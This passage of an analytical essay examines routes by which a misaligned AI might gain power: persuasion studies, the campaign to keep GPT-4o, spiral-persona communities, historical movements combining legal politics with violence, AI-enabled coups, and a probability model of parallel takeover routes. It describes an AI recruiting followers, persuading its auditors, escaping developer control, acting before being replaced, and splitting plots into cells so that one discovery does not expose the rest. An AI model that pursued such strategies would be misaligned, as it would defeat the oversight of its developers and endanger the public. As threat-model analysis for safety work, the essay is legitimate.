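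For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert argument did have a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

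The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of opportunity doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The covert group was also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

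The comparison favors open persuasion in one respect, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If the 21 points faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg's experiments did, only about 3 would remain several months later. That would still exceed the effect of covert persuasion, but by much less.

"Open" here means that the chatbot argued its case directly, not that the user knew who wanted them persuaded or why. An AI could argue openly for a charity while hiding that it controlled the charity's bank account. It might not even need to hide that it was an AI. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive with an AI label as with a label naming a human expert.

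An AI looking for allies would therefore do best with people who already talk to it at length, including the staff who test it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors, and an auditor may spend hours discussing a model's behaviour with the model itself. But the auditor's colleagues can read the transcripts, which weakens this route. Velez and colleagues similarly point out that covert persuasion of the public has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can test for it.

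### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have become attached to a chatbot without being argued into it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts, from only 381 accounts, made during nine days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

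For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted the posts by topic. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights. These are shares of posts, so a few very active people could strongly affect them. The accounts amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, though many people who missed the model would never have posted about it.

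The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with roughly two weeks' notice, even though protest was at its height. Some supporters have not given up. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes a supporter's October proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights. The supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

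If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable computers could run GPT-4o, and the company could never withdraw it. A misaligned AI would need that independence from its developer for most of its other routes to power. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that attachment is a safety concern because a model that is good at emotional conversation can lead users to oppose its retirement. But GPT-4o's supporters were loyal to a product they liked, and they pursued their own aims in public. Their campaign is not evidence that GPT-4o wanted to survive or asked anyone for help.

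Experiments show that a chatbot's design can increase users' attachment to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People were about 6 percentage points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended. This sadness grew over the month, even as people found those versions less engaging and felt less understood by them.

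Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, and found that the relationship-seeking versions raised it by less than 3 percentage points. It seems easier to make people miss a chatbot than to make them follow its suggestions. None of the suggestions in the trial involved a crime or a serious sacrifice.

### Spiral personas and other AI-centred beliefs

The closest thing so far to a following that works on an AI's behalf appeared in the spring of 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) read posts from at least several hundred accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. Lopez called these characters "spiral personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o.

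According to Lopez, the personas drew their users into projects. Users posted manifestos written by the AI, campaigned for AI rights and set up online communities. They shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions of their own persona so it could reappear on another model. Some passed encoded messages between AIs, possibly without being able to read them. A few personas wrote plans to replace human civilisation, though Lopez found the plans very silly.

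This resembles a misaligned AI recruiting followers, but the evidence is anecdotal. Lopez selected the cases by hand and gives no count of them. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) offers only the existence of such communities as evidence of how common the milder cases may be. Lopez thought the pattern most likely spread because it was good at spreading, without any AI intending it. A commenter objected to the comparison with parasites and suggested that users were trying to help what they took to be a suffering mind. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the parasite idea had so far been used mostly to describe the cases and asks what it would predict.

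Saving a persona is also different from saving an AI. A page of text can make another model adopt the same name and style, but it does not carry over the weights that store the first model's goals. A misaligned AI would gain little from followers who preserved only its character, unless the text also influenced how future models behaved. Lopez reports that some users hoped it would, and recommends that AI companies exclude such writing from their training data.

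*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. One user tried to found a church. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs and that its employees had to die, and later died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time.

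Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed, so their percentages do not apply to ordinary users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by a support group, but a count of reports does not show how common such cases are. The behaviour also varies between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), testers saw GPT-4o claim to be conscious, while GPT-5 avoided such claims and tried to calm the user.

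The best evidence for a rate comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, including financial ones. Others sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and some later regretted it. Such behaviour is closer to obedience than anything in the GPT-4o campaign. But the users had asked for instructions about their own lives, and nothing suggests that the AI was directing them towards a goal of its own.

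An AI with many users could gain many recruits even if very few people were susceptible. If one user in 10,000 would follow an AI's instructions without question, a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such people. However, most would lack useful skills or access, and an AI that tried to find the few who had them would have to approach many people who might report it.

### What devotion gives a cult or an extremist group

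The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed early American converts to the Unification Church in the 1960s and found that friendship with members mattered more than the appeal of the doctrine. An AI could offer something like friendship to millions of people at once. But a convert to a church also gains a circle of human friends who would be hard to leave, and a chatbot cannot provide that unless its followers find one another.

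Even a group that offers real companionship loses most of the people it attracts. Another sociologist, Eileen Barker, studied more than 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops near London in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years. At these rates, 1,000 guests would produce about 100 members, and more than 50 of them would leave within two years, knowing the group from the inside.

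The terrorism researchers Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone. In about 64% of cases, the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to commit some act connected with terrorism. Isolated followers inspired by an AI may likewise confide in someone, even if they have no accomplices. But in the cases studied, the family and friends did not always go to the police, and many of the attacks went ahead.

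A committed inner circle can keep a secret for a while. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Investigators only established that the movement was responsible about a year later, after its leader had fallen out with his closest aide and publicly accused her. Several members then gave evidence against others. Members had been devoted to the leader, and they stopped protecting the plotters when he turned on them.

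An AI might have fewer quarrels of this kind, because its copies could give every follower a consistent story. But it could still lose followers. Lopez found that users most often broke away from a spiral persona after it told them a lie too obvious to believe. A developer can also change a chatbot's personality overnight, a risk that human cult leaders don't usually face. The communities became noticeably quieter in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

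### Protectors or witnesses

Whether a follower protects or endangers an AI depends largely on what the follower knows. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no secret plan, so its supporters could campaign for it without the risk of exposing one. A misaligned AI could benefit from the same kind of support if it kept its supporters ignorant of its plans. But supporters who don't know the plan can't knowingly hide a server or move stolen money for it. Those who do such work can tell investigators about it, and the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved.

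An AI that recruits by text also leaves each recruit with a written record, whereas human conspirators can meet in person and put nothing in writing. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues supplied an average of more than 20,000 messages each, many of them through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. An AI could ask its followers to delete their messages, but the company that runs the chatbot may have copies.

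A witness is useful only if someone takes the report seriously. Hundreds of people have already claimed that a chatbot is conscious or has given them a special mission, so a true report of recruitment by an AI might sound like another delusion. Investigators would need something they could check, such as a payment or the location of a computer. Paid helpers might be more dangerous to the AI as witnesses than believers, because they would have receipts and would not be known for mystical beliefs.

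Followers are most valuable to an AI if they can keep it running without its developer's permission. GPT-4o's supporters had to persuade OpenAI because the company controlled the servers, and they succeeded only for a few months. Ten people with a copy of the weights and enough computing power would not need to persuade anyone. But any of the ten could lead the police to the copy.

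## Combining legal politics with force or subversion

An AI's followers could help it lawfully, by voting, founding companies or taking jobs in government. They could also hide servers or move stolen money, but followers who do this can become witnesses against the AI. Many human movements have combined legal and illegal work by running a legal party alongside an armed or secret organisation. The party can raise money openly and carry on if the police break up the other organisation, which can threaten opponents in ways that the party can't. But the connection between them can discredit the party or give the government a reason to ban both.

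### The Nazi party's promise to obey the law

In November 1923, Hitler tried to seize power in Munich by force and failed within a day. His party's paramilitary, the SA, had about 3,000 members in March 1923, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The SA*. The authorities arrested Hitler, banned the party and dissolved the SA, but Ernst Röhm, later its chief of staff, kept organising paramilitaries under another name. A court convicted Hitler of treason, but he was free by the end of 1924. After he promised the Bavarian government that he would obey the law, it lifted the ban on his party, and the SA formally reappeared in February 1925.

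The party now sought votes. Seats in parliament brought protection as well as influence. Joseph Goebbels, one of 12 Nazis elected in 1928, boasted that his seat gave him immunity from prosecution and free rail travel. Meanwhile, the SA disrupted opponents' meetings, fought other paramilitaries in the streets and intimidated Jews, Roma, Communists and Social Democrats. It grew from 60,000 members in 1930 to 445,000 by August 1932. The party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Combining electoral politics with violence cannot explain all of that rise, because the party had already been doing so for three years before its poor result in 1928. The biggest change after 1928 was the Great Depression.

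Hitler had to reassure conservatives without losing the SA. In September 1930 he testified at the trial of three army officers accused of forming Nazi cells in the army. According to the history association Weimarer Republik e.V., he told the court that he would take power by constitutional means, a promise that became known as the "oath of legality". In the same testimony, he said that heads would roll once the Nazis governed (German History in Documents and Images, *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig*, 1930).

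SA units in Berlin rebelled in 1930 and 1931, partly over money and partly because they thought elections were not bringing them closer to power.

The promises did not convince everyone in authority either. JTA's *Hitler Swears to Be Loyal to German Republic and Obey Its Laws* reports that in early 1932 Hitler swore to uphold the constitution as he took up an official post. On the same day, a disciplinary court for the Berlin police ruled that his party aimed to overthrow the state by force and ordered the dismissal of every officer who belonged to it.

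Wilhelm Groener, the interior and defence minister, was sure that the SA had to be banned. In a letter of April 1932 (*Wilhelm Groener on Banning the SA (1932)*), he wrote that its leaders had given him thick volumes of declarations of legality, which he could use against them. But he thought the Nazi movement as a whole was too strong to suppress. He wanted to bring the Nazis into coalitions in some of the German states and "cure them of their utopias by constructive government work", while never letting them govern alone.

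In April 1932, Paul von Hindenburg beat Hitler in the presidential election by 53% to 36.8%. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *April 1932*, house searches then turned up evidence of Nazi plans for mobilisation and subversion, and state governments pressed for a ban on the SA. The national government imposed one on 13 April. The newspaper report *Blow to Hitler* quotes the government's complaint that such organisations formed "a state within the state" and says Hitler accepted the decision meekly.

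The ban on the SA lasted two months. Some army leaders saw the SA as a source of recruits and helped to force Groener out of the defence ministry. The next chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban on 14 June so that the Nazis would tolerate his government, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *June 1932*. Political violence killed about 100 people in Prussia over the next five weeks. In January 1933, conservatives persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor, in a cabinet where they expected to control him.

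The authorities had therefore known about the SA and its plans for months before Hitler took office. He still gained power because several powerful people thought they could use his movement. By 1934 the SA had about four million members and Hitler saw it as a threat to his power, so he had Röhm and other leaders murdered.

### The Communist International's written instructions

The Communist International (Comintern), a Moscow-based association of revolutionary parties, put its two-track policy in writing in 1920, when it adopted 21 conditions for membership. *The Comintern's Twenty-One Conditions, 1920* (Riddell, 2022) attributes the first 19 to Lenin.

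The third condition was based on the belief that Europe and America were entering a civil war, in which communists could not trust the law to protect them. Every party therefore had to build a parallel organisation to help it at the decisive moment. An early English version of the Communist International (1920) text calls this "a parallel illegal apparatus", while Riddell's newer translation has "parallel organisational apparatus". In both versions, parties had to combine legal and illegal work wherever emergency laws stopped them from operating openly. They also had to spread propaganda in the army, illegally if necessary. In public, they ran candidates for parliament and formed cells inside trade unions, all under the control of the party leadership.

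The United States shows what legal and underground work each contributed. Communists there had gone underground after mass arrests in 1919 and 1920. In December 1921, they and other left-wing socialists founded a legal Workers' Party with about 5,000 paying members. By March 1923, the party claimed well over 20,000 in an advertisement at the front of the American edition of the Communist International's conditions (1923).

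A secret party continued behind the legal Workers' Party. In August 1922, an informer led federal agents to its convention in the Michigan woods, where they and local police arrested 17 people and dug up barrels of records. Prosecutors charged individuals but did not charge the Workers' Party, and the jury could not reach a verdict on the best-known defendant. The secret party, which had mostly brought arrests, dissolved itself the following year with Moscow's approval. The legal party had brought in members and survived the raid.

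Writing the policy down also gave opponents evidence. Anyone could buy the American edition for 20 cents and read that member parties had to prepare for illegal work. Anti-communists were still using the text in 1946, when a Washington publisher reprinted it in a book called *Blueprint for World Conquest*.

The conditions also lost the communists allies. Parties had to remove moderates from every responsible post. Parties that had not yet changed their policies could join only if at least two-thirds of their central committee had publicly supported joining before the congress. At the Italian Socialist Party's own congress in January 1921, communists with about a third of the votes walked out and founded their own party. The Italian left was still divided when Mussolini took power in 1922.

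Governments reacted very differently. Estonia crushed its communists after a few hundred of them tried to seize the capital in December 1924. Germany banned its Communist Party for a few months after a failed uprising in 1923, then let it contest elections for nearly nine years. When the Nazis came to power, they arrested thousands of Communists within weeks, and the party was left with only small resistance groups despite having prepared for illegal work for more than a decade. Its secret organisation was much less useful as a fallback against the Nazis than it had been against a government that obeyed its own laws.

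### Sinn Féin and the IRA

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In 1974 the British government lifted a ban there on the IRA's political wing, Sinn Féin, hoping to draw republicans into politics. The party made little use of its legal status until April 1981, when Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner on hunger strike, won a seat in the British parliament. For more than a decade afterwards, Sinn Féin regularly contested elections while the IRA went on fighting. The two campaigns are the leading example in Matanock's *Using violence, seeking votes*, which introduces a dataset on armed groups that take part in elections.

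In the 1983 British general election, Sinn Féin won 13% of the vote in Northern Ireland. This made it harder for the British government to describe the IRA as a gang with no public support. The party also ran advice centres that helped people with housing and welfare payments. Matanock suggests in *What We Know about Militant Groups as Political Parties* that armed groups may be more likely to contest elections while fighting if they also provide services to the people whose votes they want.

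Sinn Féin then began to lose support because of the IRA's violence. In November 1987 an IRA bomb killed 11 people at a war memorial ceremony in Enniskillen, and *Votes and violence* (Heger, 2015) describes how the IRA and Sinn Féin scrambled to repair their public image. By 1992 Sinn Féin's share of the vote was down to 10%, and its president, Gerry Adams, had lost his seat. Elections also used up money that some IRA members wanted for weapons, and the party's elected councillors were easier for loyalist gunmen to find than members of a secret army. Heger also compared many rebel groups and found that those taking part in democratic elections were less likely to attack civilians, so a party that needs votes can restrain the armed organisation beside it.

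The British government penalized Sinn Féin for its connection to the IRA but did not ban the party. A 1981 law barred people serving long prison sentences from standing for parliament. From 1988 to 1994, broadcasters could not air the voices of Sinn Féin's representatives, so they hired actors to read the words. From 1989, candidates for local councils had to declare that they would not support terrorism. Banning the party would have left about 100,000 voters without the party they had chosen and made negotiation harder.

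Sinn Féin accepted the 1998 peace settlement, and the IRA declared an end to its armed campaign in 2005. Northern Ireland remained in the United Kingdom, so neither politics nor violence had achieved the movement's main aim. But the legal party gave the movement a way to continue when it stopped fighting, and the party did better in elections without the violence, winning about 22% of the vote in 2001, four years into the IRA's final ceasefire.

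### How often the combination helps

These three movements are well known partly because they became powerful, so a fair test also has to include groups that tried the same approach and disappeared.

Matanock's data cover 752 militant groups, of which 102 took part in elections between 1970 and 2010. Most did so after the fighting ended, and only 21, about 3% of the total, did so while still fighting. She counts a group only if it openly ran candidates through its own party or an announced ally, and she leaves out most local elections. Secret support for politicians is probably much more common. In a later article, *What Happens When Armed Groups Endorse Politicians?* (2020), Matanock says that she and Paul Staniland, also a political scientist, suspect that most armed groups try to influence elections in some way. The data don't record whether groups achieved their aims, so they cannot show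 whether combining elections with fighting worked.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, measured whether 106 largely nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded in removing a government, expelling an occupier or founding a new state. They counted partial successes as failures. Some of the campaigns had an armed group fighting the same opponent at the same time.

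| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Outside the movement | 19 | 53% |
| Inside the movement | 29 | 41% |

Of the campaigns with an armed group of either kind, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of those without one. If armed groups made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The gap remained statistically uncertain when Chenoweth and Schock allowed for other factors, such as how democratic the country was. They found no sign that armed groups helped campaigns in general.

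The study found that campaigns with an armed group attracted about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, after adjusting for country size. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed, so armed groups may reduce a campaign's chances by frightening people away. The cause could also run the other way, with campaigns taking up arms because they are small.

In South Africa, the effect of combining armed and peaceful resistance varied over time. Membership of the African National Congress (ANC) rose from about 7,000 to 100,000 during a campaign of peaceful defiance in 1952. After the ANC founded an armed wing in the early 1960s, the government jailed its commanders for life, and by 1964 both the armed wing and the campaigns of civil resistance had collapsed. In the 1980s the ANC carried out attacks that were largely symbolic, while strikes and boycotts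 did most of the damage to the apartheid government. Chenoweth and Schock judge that the 1980s attacks helped slightly, mainly by raising morale.

An armed group outside a peaceful movement can make the movement's moderates look like the safer choice. In the Philippines, a communist insurgency made the peaceful opposition to Ferdinand Marcos more attractive to worried elites and to the United States. Marcos also used the insurgency to justify repression, and Chenoweth and Schock conclude that the two effects may have cancelled each other out.

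Chenoweth's later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), similarly concludes that organised armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success. But this research covers movements that rely overwhelmingly on peaceful methods and whose leaders reject violence, so it is weaker evidence about organisations such as the Nazi party, whose leaders planned to use violence.

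When a group attacks civilians, its political allies usually lose votes. Yet *Voting in the Shadow of Violence*, a study of Peru, found that these losses were local and that insurgents probably gained more from the violence than their allied parties lost. A group that fights in one province and campaigns in another may therefore avoid much of the electoral loss.

Governments often have their own reasons to leave an armed group alone. Staniland (2015) argues in *Armed Groups and Militarized Elections* that a government's response depends on the group's ideology and its usefulness in elections, and that a well-organised group can resist attempts to control it. Papen's decision to lift the ban on the SA fits this well. So does a case from Punjab that Staniland describes in *Reexamining ballots and bullets*. In the early 1980s, leaders of India's Congress Party supported a militant group there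 because they thought it would help them win elections. The group turned against the state, and the insurgency that followed lasted a decade.

### An AI would have to borrow legal rights

A misaligned AI could not found its own equivalent of Sinn Féin, because it cannot vote, stand for office or, in most places, own property or sue. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that under patent law an inventor must be a person, and an American appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Union has not created such a status.

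An AI could still act through a company, which can lobby officials and, in the United States, spend money on political advertising. Normally a company has human directors or owners who could discover what the AI was doing. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might allow an AI to control a company with no human members. Other lawyers disagree, and a bank would probably still ask who was behind the company.

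Legal politics would be a poor fallback for a misaligned AI because the AI would depend on someone else's rights. The German government had to issue a decree to ban the SA, and British ministers had to consider Sinn Féin's voters, but a developer can withdraw an AI model without a trial. The AI would be better protected if a company or ministry relied on it, because its users would then have their own reasons to object to its removal.

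The unlawful track would also work differently. The SA frightened people because everyone could see it marching. If an AI had secretly broken into a power company, nobody would be afraid until it revealed the break-in, which would start an investigation. The AI could still use a hidden track to get money, information or extra computing power, but it would have to give up the protection of secrecy to use the track as a threat.

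An AI might therefore do better to attach itself to people who already have power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they point out that even dictators now depend on other people, and that AI could remove this dependence in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

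Davidson et al. describe a plan for humans who use AI, but it could also give a misaligned AI legal and unlawful routes to power at once. Suppose a president orders AI systems to run the army's communications and watch for disloyal officers. The systems would have legal authority from the president while taking part in an unlawful plot, and officials who objected would be opposing their own government. Matanock notes that politicians with ties to armed groups face less risk of punishment if they control the police or the courts, and the same would be true of a president with ties to an AI.

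The president would face the problem that Congress Party leaders faced in Punjab. One comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI did then hand power to the plotter, this would suggest it was aligned with that person.

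An AI in this position could wait for an ambitious human to plan the coup and offer it a role. Until then, it would have no secret organisation for anyone to find. But it would have a chance only when someone was willing to attempt a coup, and the plot could fail for ordinary human reasons, such as a general changing sides.

To make coups harder, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. An audit that looked only for loyalty to a particular person could miss an AI with its own goals. Using several suppliers would help against both kinds of AI, provided the suppliers' systems did not cooperate.

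## When adding a route raises the odds of success and when it lowers them

The Enniskillen bomb hurt Sinn Féin because voters connected the party with the IRA. A second route to power might similarly lead investigators to an AI's first route, but it might also succeed where the first fails. A simple probability model can separate these effects. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often an AI's routes would succeed or how quickly people would find them.

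### A model of parallel routes

Suppose an AI runs n identical routes at once and needs only one to succeed. Let a be the chance that a route, run on its own, succeeds before anyone discovers it. As before, c is the spread of exposure, the chance that discovering one route ends all the others.

Consider the first event on any of the routes. It is a success with probability a, and then the AI has won. Otherwise it is a discovery, which ends the whole project with probability c. If it doesn't, the AI loses one route and carries on with n − 1. The chance that the first event is a discovery and that the other routes survive it is therefore

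r = (1 − a)(1 − c).

The AI wins at the first event with probability a, at the second with probability ar, at the third with probability ar², and so on. Each event uses up a route, so there can be at most n of them. Adding the probabilities gives the AI's total chance of success:

P = a + ar + ar² + … + arⁿ⁻¹ = a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

The table gives P when each route has a 10% chance of success.

| Number of routes | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
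|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 18% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 53% | 18% | 10% |

If the discovery of one route never affects the others, running ten routes instead of one raises the AI's chance of success from 10% to 65%. If any discovery ends every route, ten routes are no better than one, because the first success or discovery decides the outcome and has a 10% chance of being a success.

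Even a small c makes later routes much less valuable, because each one adds only r times as much as the one before. When c is 0.1, the second route adds about 8 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.5. However many routes the AI adds, its chance of success can't exceed a/(1 − r), about 53% in this case.

The limit is especially severe for poor plans. If each route has a 1% chance of success and discoveries never spread, a hundred routes give the AI a 63% chance. But if c is 0.1, even unlimited routes give it only about a 9% chance, which is worse than one route with a 10% chance. Sable's strategy of trying several things at once is therefore good only if the attempts are fairly promising or their discovery rarely spreads.

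In the model, any single success also counts as a takeover, whereas a successful business would give an AI only money. If the AI needs two of its ten routes to succeed, its chance is 26% when discoveries never spread to other routes. The chance falls to 1% when any discovery ends every route, because both successes then have to come before the first discovery. Spreading discoveries therefore hurt an AI more if it has to combine several successes.

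### Plans that take time

In this model, an extra route can be useless, but it never lowers the AI's chance of success, because the model assumes a route is as likely to succeed in its first week as in any later one. Many real plans need months of work before they can succeed, and investigators could find them during those months.

Suppose instead that every route takes exactly a year and has a 50% chance of staying hidden for that long. If discovering one route ends them all, the AI wins only if every route stays hidden. Its chance is 50% with one route, 25% with two and 0.1% with ten.

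The AI wins if at least one route stays hidden and no discovery exposes the other routes. If a discovery has a 10% chance of exposing the others (c = 0.1), each route has a 50% chance of staying hidden and a 45% chance of being found without exposing the others, for a 95% chance of not exposing them. With n routes, the AI's chance of winning is 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ. The second term removes the cases in which investigators find every route separately.

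| Number of routes | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

Here the AI is most likely to succeed with four routes, and it is less likely to succeed with twenty than with one. If c is 0.5, adding a second route leaves the AI's chance of success at 50%, and adding a third lowers it to 41%.

Optimists argue that every extra plan leaves more traces, and slow plans, at least, support this argument. Building a factory in secret gives people months to notice before the AI gains anything. A theft of cryptocurrency might succeed within minutes, so investigators would have less time to stop it, though they could still trace the money later.

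### Adding a weaker route

An AI's routes would also differ in quality. We can compare them by giving each one a success rate s and an exposure rate e. A success rate of 0.1 a year means that the route would take ten years on average to succeed if nothing stopped it first. The route's chance of succeeding before anyone discovers it is s/(s + e).

Suppose an AI's main route has a success rate of 0.1 and an exposure rate of 0.1, which gives the AI a 50% chance of success. It adds a weaker route with a success rate of 0.01 and an exposure rate of 0.09, which would have a 10% chance by itself. If exposure of one route never ends the other, the addition raises the AI's overall chance to 55%. If it always does, the addition lowers that chance to 37%, because it nearly doubles the total exposure rate but raises the total success rate only from 0.1 to 0.11. The addition helps only if c, the probability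 that exposure of one route ends the other, is below about 0.27.

When c is 1, the AI's overall chance of success is an average of its routes' separate chances, with faster routes weighted more heavily. Adding a route with a below-average chance therefore lowers the overall chance. An AI that could rank its routes would start with the best one, so each route it added would probably be worse than those it already had. A worse route could still raise the overall chance if it helped the others, for instance by earning money they could use.

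### When the AI is short of time

An AI might lose its opportunity even if nobody discovered what it was doing. Its developer could replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI could take power first.

Suppose each route succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year and is discovered at the same rate, and discovery of any route ends the whole project. Suppose an outside event, such as the AI's replacement, also ends the project at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. The AI then succeeds 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 25% of the time with one route and 1/(1 + 1 + 0.2) = 45% of the time with ten.

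The extra routes speed up success and discovery equally, so the outside event has less time to happen. On average, the project ends after two and a half years with one route and after about five and a half months with ten. But adding routes can't raise the AI's chance of success above 50%, the chance it would have with one route and no outside event.

If the outside event comes once a year on average, ten routes raise the AI's chance of winning from 8% to 33%, a fourfold increase, compared with less than a twofold increase in the previous example. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon would have a much stronger reason to try many routes at once, especially if it didn't expect its successor to share its goals.

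Running more routes saves time only if one of them might succeed early. Ten plans that each take a year still take a year when run in parallel, and they give investigators ten chances to find something.

### When routes make each other easier or harder to find

We have assumed so far that adding a route does not change how quickly people discover the others. In practice it might, because the AI would have more to coordinate and its opponents would have more to watch.

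In the case with no outside event, where one route has a 50% chance and any discovery ends the whole attempt, connections between routes lower the AI's chance of success. Suppose each of ten routes has to exchange messages or money with the other nine, and each connection adds 0.01 to a route's exposure rate. Each route's rate rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and the AI's chance falls to 34%. With twenty routes connected in the same way, it falls to 26%.

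Coordination can still be worthwhile if it makes each route more likely to succeed. To bring the AI's chance back to 50%, coordination would have to raise each route's success rate to 0.19 as well. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) studies this trade-off in criminal organisations. Sharing information widely can make a group more efficient, partly by building trust, but also makes it more vulnerable to the police. The paper uses this trade-off to explain why some groups have hierarchies and others divide into cells.

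Dividing routes into separate cells can help even if discovering one route ends every route in its cell. Suppose an AI has ten routes, each with a 10% chance of success. If all ten are connected, so that one discovery ends them all, the AI's overall chance is 10%. If it divides them into five separate pairs, so that a discovery ends only the pair it occurs in, its chance is 41%. Ten fully separate routes would give it a 65% chance. But if combining the routes in each pair doubled the pair's chance to 20%, the five pairs would do slightly better, at 67%.

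The plotters' choices thus partly determine c, and the plotters may respond to how well investigators follow connections. *Criminal Network Formation and Optimal Detection Policy* models a "cascade of detection", in which catching one criminal leads the police to the people connected to him. It proves that the criminal network is at least as dense under a full cascade as under a partial one. This is probably because once the police can follow every connection, two criminals who already share an associate add little risk by dealing with each other directly. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected any discovery to end all its routes would have no reason to keep them apart, and might coordinate them more closely.

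More routes might also overstretch the defenders. If running ten routes cuts each one's exposure rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the AI's chance of success rises from 50% to 67%, even though any discovery still ends the whole attempt. If a fixed team of investigators has to cover all ten and each route's exposure rate falls to 0.01, the chance is 91%, because the team makes discoveries only as often as it would with one route, while successes come ten times as fast.

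Whether this would happen depends on how many of the routes the same defenders have to watch. A bank's fraud team doesn't get busier when an AI also recruits followers, so an AI that tried ten different routes might not overstretch any of the defenders. Ten frauds against the same bank could overwhelm the team, but they would probably resemble one another, and investigators who understood one could look for the rest. The routes most likely to overstretch defenders may therefore also have the highest c.

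The value of c can matter more than either effect. Suppose coordination raises each route's exposure rate to 0.19 and the rate stays there. Ten routes still give the AI better odds than one if c is below about 0.53, and they give it an 84% chance of success if c is 0.1. However, investigators would follow messages and payments from one route to the next, so an AI might struggle to coordinate its routes closely while keeping c low.

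### How many targets would an attacker choose?

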